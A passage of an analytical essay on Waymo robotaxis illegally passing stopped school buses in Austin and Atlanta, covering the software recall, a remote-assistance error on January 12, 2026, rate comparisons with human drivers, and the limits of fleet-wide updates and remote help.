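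Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while examining a rise in such incidents. Between November 5 and 17, the company updated every affected car to remove this priority. Waymo linked 12 citations and no collisions to the fault.

By then the Austin school district had a much longer list of incidents. In November it sent Waymo a letter citing 19 of them and asked the company to stop driving when students travel to and from school. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it would comply, whether it had a fix and whether it planned a recall. Waymo announced the recall on December 5 but did not suspend service, because it believed the new software was good enough, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

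The violations continued. CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* reports 20 incidents in Austin and six in Atlanta as of December 5, and the district said the 20th Austin citation came after Waymo reported the fix. By late January, Austin had at least two dozen incidents, at least four of them since the update, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Education Week (2026) puts the Austin total at 23 and reports that bus cameras recorded the incidents.

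### The wrong answer on January 12

At least one of the later incidents involved a human error. At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up students on East Oltorf Street in Austin, a road with two through lanes in each direction and no divider. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

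Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, another car passed on the Waymo's side of the road. A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, five of them with human drivers, and nobody was hurt.

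The software did the hard part by stopping before anyone else and requesting help, and the worker made the final mistake that let it go. But the software was uncertain about a bus with flashing lights and two extended stop arms, which an attentive person should easily recognise in daylight and clear weather. The human drivers probably recognised the bus, and some may not have cared.

"Passing a stopped school bus" therefore covers several faults. The August release made cars move off on the assumption that they were in the way, while the January car moved off because a person gave it a wrong answer. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the August release, although the two districts had counted 26 incidents by early December. Some of the other 14 may not have led to a citation, but some may have had causes that fixing the release would not remove.

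### Whether the fix worked

On November 9, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the recall's remedy was adequate. It had closed its original investigation shortly before, according to EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026). The Straits Times reported that most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the remedy was complete.

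This alone doesn't prove the update was useless, because the periods before and after it differ so much in length. The faulty release was widely in use for about nine weeks. Roughly a year passed between the end of the update and the query, including perhaps 36 weeks of school. If there had been 25 incidents before and 30 after, the weekly rate would have fallen by 70%, from 2.8 to 0.8. The fleet also grew, so the rate per vehicle would have fallen further. But 30 incidents after the update would still mean it hadn't fully fixed the problem.

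Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because schools were closed for part of that time and a citation depends on someone recording and reporting the car. Waymo's own cameras should provide a more complete count of violations, because they are running whenever its cars meet a school bus.

### Ten thousand human violations

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told CBS News in January that the company's performance around school buses was "superior to human drivers". He said that the Austin district had reduced human violations from more than 10,000 a year, and that Waymo's cars safely handled thousands of school-bus encounters a week across the country.

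There are far more human drivers in Austin than Waymo cars, so these totals can't be compared directly. We need the rate per encounter:

violation rate = times a driver illegally passed a stopped bus / times a driver met one

Nobody seems to have published how often Waymo's cars and human drivers in Austin met a stopped school bus. The school district counted about 24 violations by Waymo in roughly the first half of the school year. At 10,000 a year, human drivers would have committed about 5,000 in the same time, so Waymo's share was about 0.5%. Its cars did better than people only if they made up more than 0.5% of the vehicles that met a stopped bus. If human violations had already fallen to 5,000 a year, the threshold would be about 1%.

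Waymo's share was probably not that high. Its cars had driven 21.1 million miles in Austin by June 2026. Traffic in the United States averages a little under 10,000 miles per resident a year, which would be about 10 billion miles for a city of roughly a million people. Even if Waymo had driven its whole Austin total in one year, that would have been only 0.2% of the traffic. Leaving out freeways, where school buses don't pick up children, might double that to 0.4%.

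This estimate is crude, since robotaxis concentrate in some districts and may meet more buses there. But it means the 10,000 figure does not support Waymo's claim for the autumn of 2025, and Waymo's cars may even have been worse than human drivers around school buses. They could still have been much safer overall, as the crash records suggest. The comparison may be very different for the period since March.

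The January 12 incident has the same gap. Five human drivers passed the bus, but the NTSB's account does not include how many stopped. The share of human drivers who broke the law would be half if five others stopped, but only 5% if 95 did. Human errors are also not fully independent, because drivers copy each other, as when a car followed the Waymo past the bus.

Useful rates would not take long to collect. Suppose people illegally pass one in every 1,000 stopped buses they meet. By the rule of three, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters without a violation to show that its cars do better. If "thousands" a week means 3,000, that would take one week. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 clean encounters, or ten weeks. To measure the human rate, the district could use its bus cameras to count the drivers who stop as well as those who don't.

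### One update for every car

Shared software also lets one repair correct the whole fleet. Waymo began sending out a fix for the towed-pickup error nine days after the two collisions in Phoenix, and all 444 cars had it within 32 days, faster than an instructor could correct that many human drivers. Even cars that had never encountered a vehicle towed at an angle benefited from what Waymo learned from the collisions.

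How much harm a shared fault does depends on how fast the repair arrives:

failures before the repair = cars × meetings per car per week × chance of failing × weeks until the repair

If each of 3,000 cars meets a situation once a year and always fails in it, the fleet will have about 58 failures a week. That adds up to about 115 failures if the repair takes two weeks and about 460 if it takes eight. A larger fleet has more failures in the same time. Waymo recalled 444 vehicles in February 2024 and 4,488 in November 2026, so it would now have to repair such a fault ten times as fast to keep the number of failures the same.

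Updates can also spread new faults, as the August 2025 release did. Companies try to limit this by updating a few cars first, but a small trial is likely to miss a rare fault. If Waymo's fleet met 2,000 school buses a week, the minimum for "thousands", then 12 citations in about seven weeks is roughly one for every 1,200 buses. A trial on 1% of the fleet would meet 20 buses a week and take more than a year, on average, to produce one citation. The true failure rate was probably higher, because bus cameras and police don't catch every violation, but even at five times that rate the trial would take about 12 weeks to produce one failure.

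A better safeguard would be to test each new release on recordings of earlier encounters. At the same failure rate, a test on 14,000 recorded school-bus encounters would reveal about a dozen failures before the release reached any car. But engineers would have to think of testing school buses in advance, and the August change affected how the software predicted the behavior of road users in general.

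The school-bus and construction-zone records show that a repair can reach every car and still leave part of the problem unsolved. An update works best for a narrow fault with a known cause, such as wrongly predicting how a towed vehicle will move. Cars can fail in construction zones in more than one way, so a fix for the seven cars that drove between cones may do little for the next car that misses a ramp sign.

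### Remote assistance as a remedy

Companies rely partly on people to handle open-ended situations like these. Waymo's remedy for freeway construction zones included more remote assistance for cars already inside them. Koopman considers this help essential to safety and argues that companies should train, qualify and monitor the workers who provide it.

Remote assistance can keep a failure from repeating across a fleet, because two workers are less likely than two copies of a program to make the same mistake. But a car will not request help if its software fails to detect a chain or decides with high confidence to drive into a flood. Remote assistance works best when the software has trouble interpreting a scene, detects that it is uncertain, and the car can safely wait.

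The Austin car was in exactly that position and still drove past the bus, so it is worth asking how much one answer should count. Suppose the software had put the chance of active signals at 60%, and workers give the wrong answer 2% of the time. Bayes' rule gives the odds after a "No":

(0.6 / 0.4) × (0.02 / 0.98) = 0.03

The chance that the signals are active is then still about 3%. If wrongly passing a school bus is 99 times as bad as waiting unnecessarily, the car should move only when that chance is below 1%, by the same reasoning as the braking rule. So it should have stayed put or asked someone else. A second independent "No" would reduce the chance to about 0.06%.

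The numbers are invented, but asking a second worker is an easy remedy when the car has already stopped, since it takes only a few seconds. It would help less if both workers were looking at the same unclear picture, and a car on a freeway may not have time to wait for a second opinion.

A power cut can also leave many cars needing help at once. In December 2025, a fire cut power to part of San Francisco, and Waymo's cars stalled at dark traffic lights and blocked streets. Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* (2026) reports that staff had to retrieve at least 63 of the cars by hand, that Waymo suspended its service, and that one emergency vehicle was held up for 40 minutes. These figures may be unreliable, because the same article misreports what the remote worker was asked in Austin.

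Assuming the cars recognised that the lights were dark, they failed mainly in deciding what to do. Stopping is safe for one car at one junction, but the harm came from many cars stopping together. Human drivers faced the same dark lights, but some would have been bold and others timid, so traffic could keep moving. The cars shared the same fault, even though the power cut came from outside their software.

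Remote assistance workers would struggle to handle a surge like this. Suppose 500 cars each request help once an hour on a normal day, and each request takes a worker 30 seconds. On average, about four workers are busy. If every car instead reaches a dark traffic light every two minutes and requests help each time, the company needs 125 workers at once. It could keep that many on call for emergencies or reduce how often the cars need help. California drivers learn to treat a dark signal as a stop sign for everyone, and a computer driver that could reliably do the same would not need help at most junctions.
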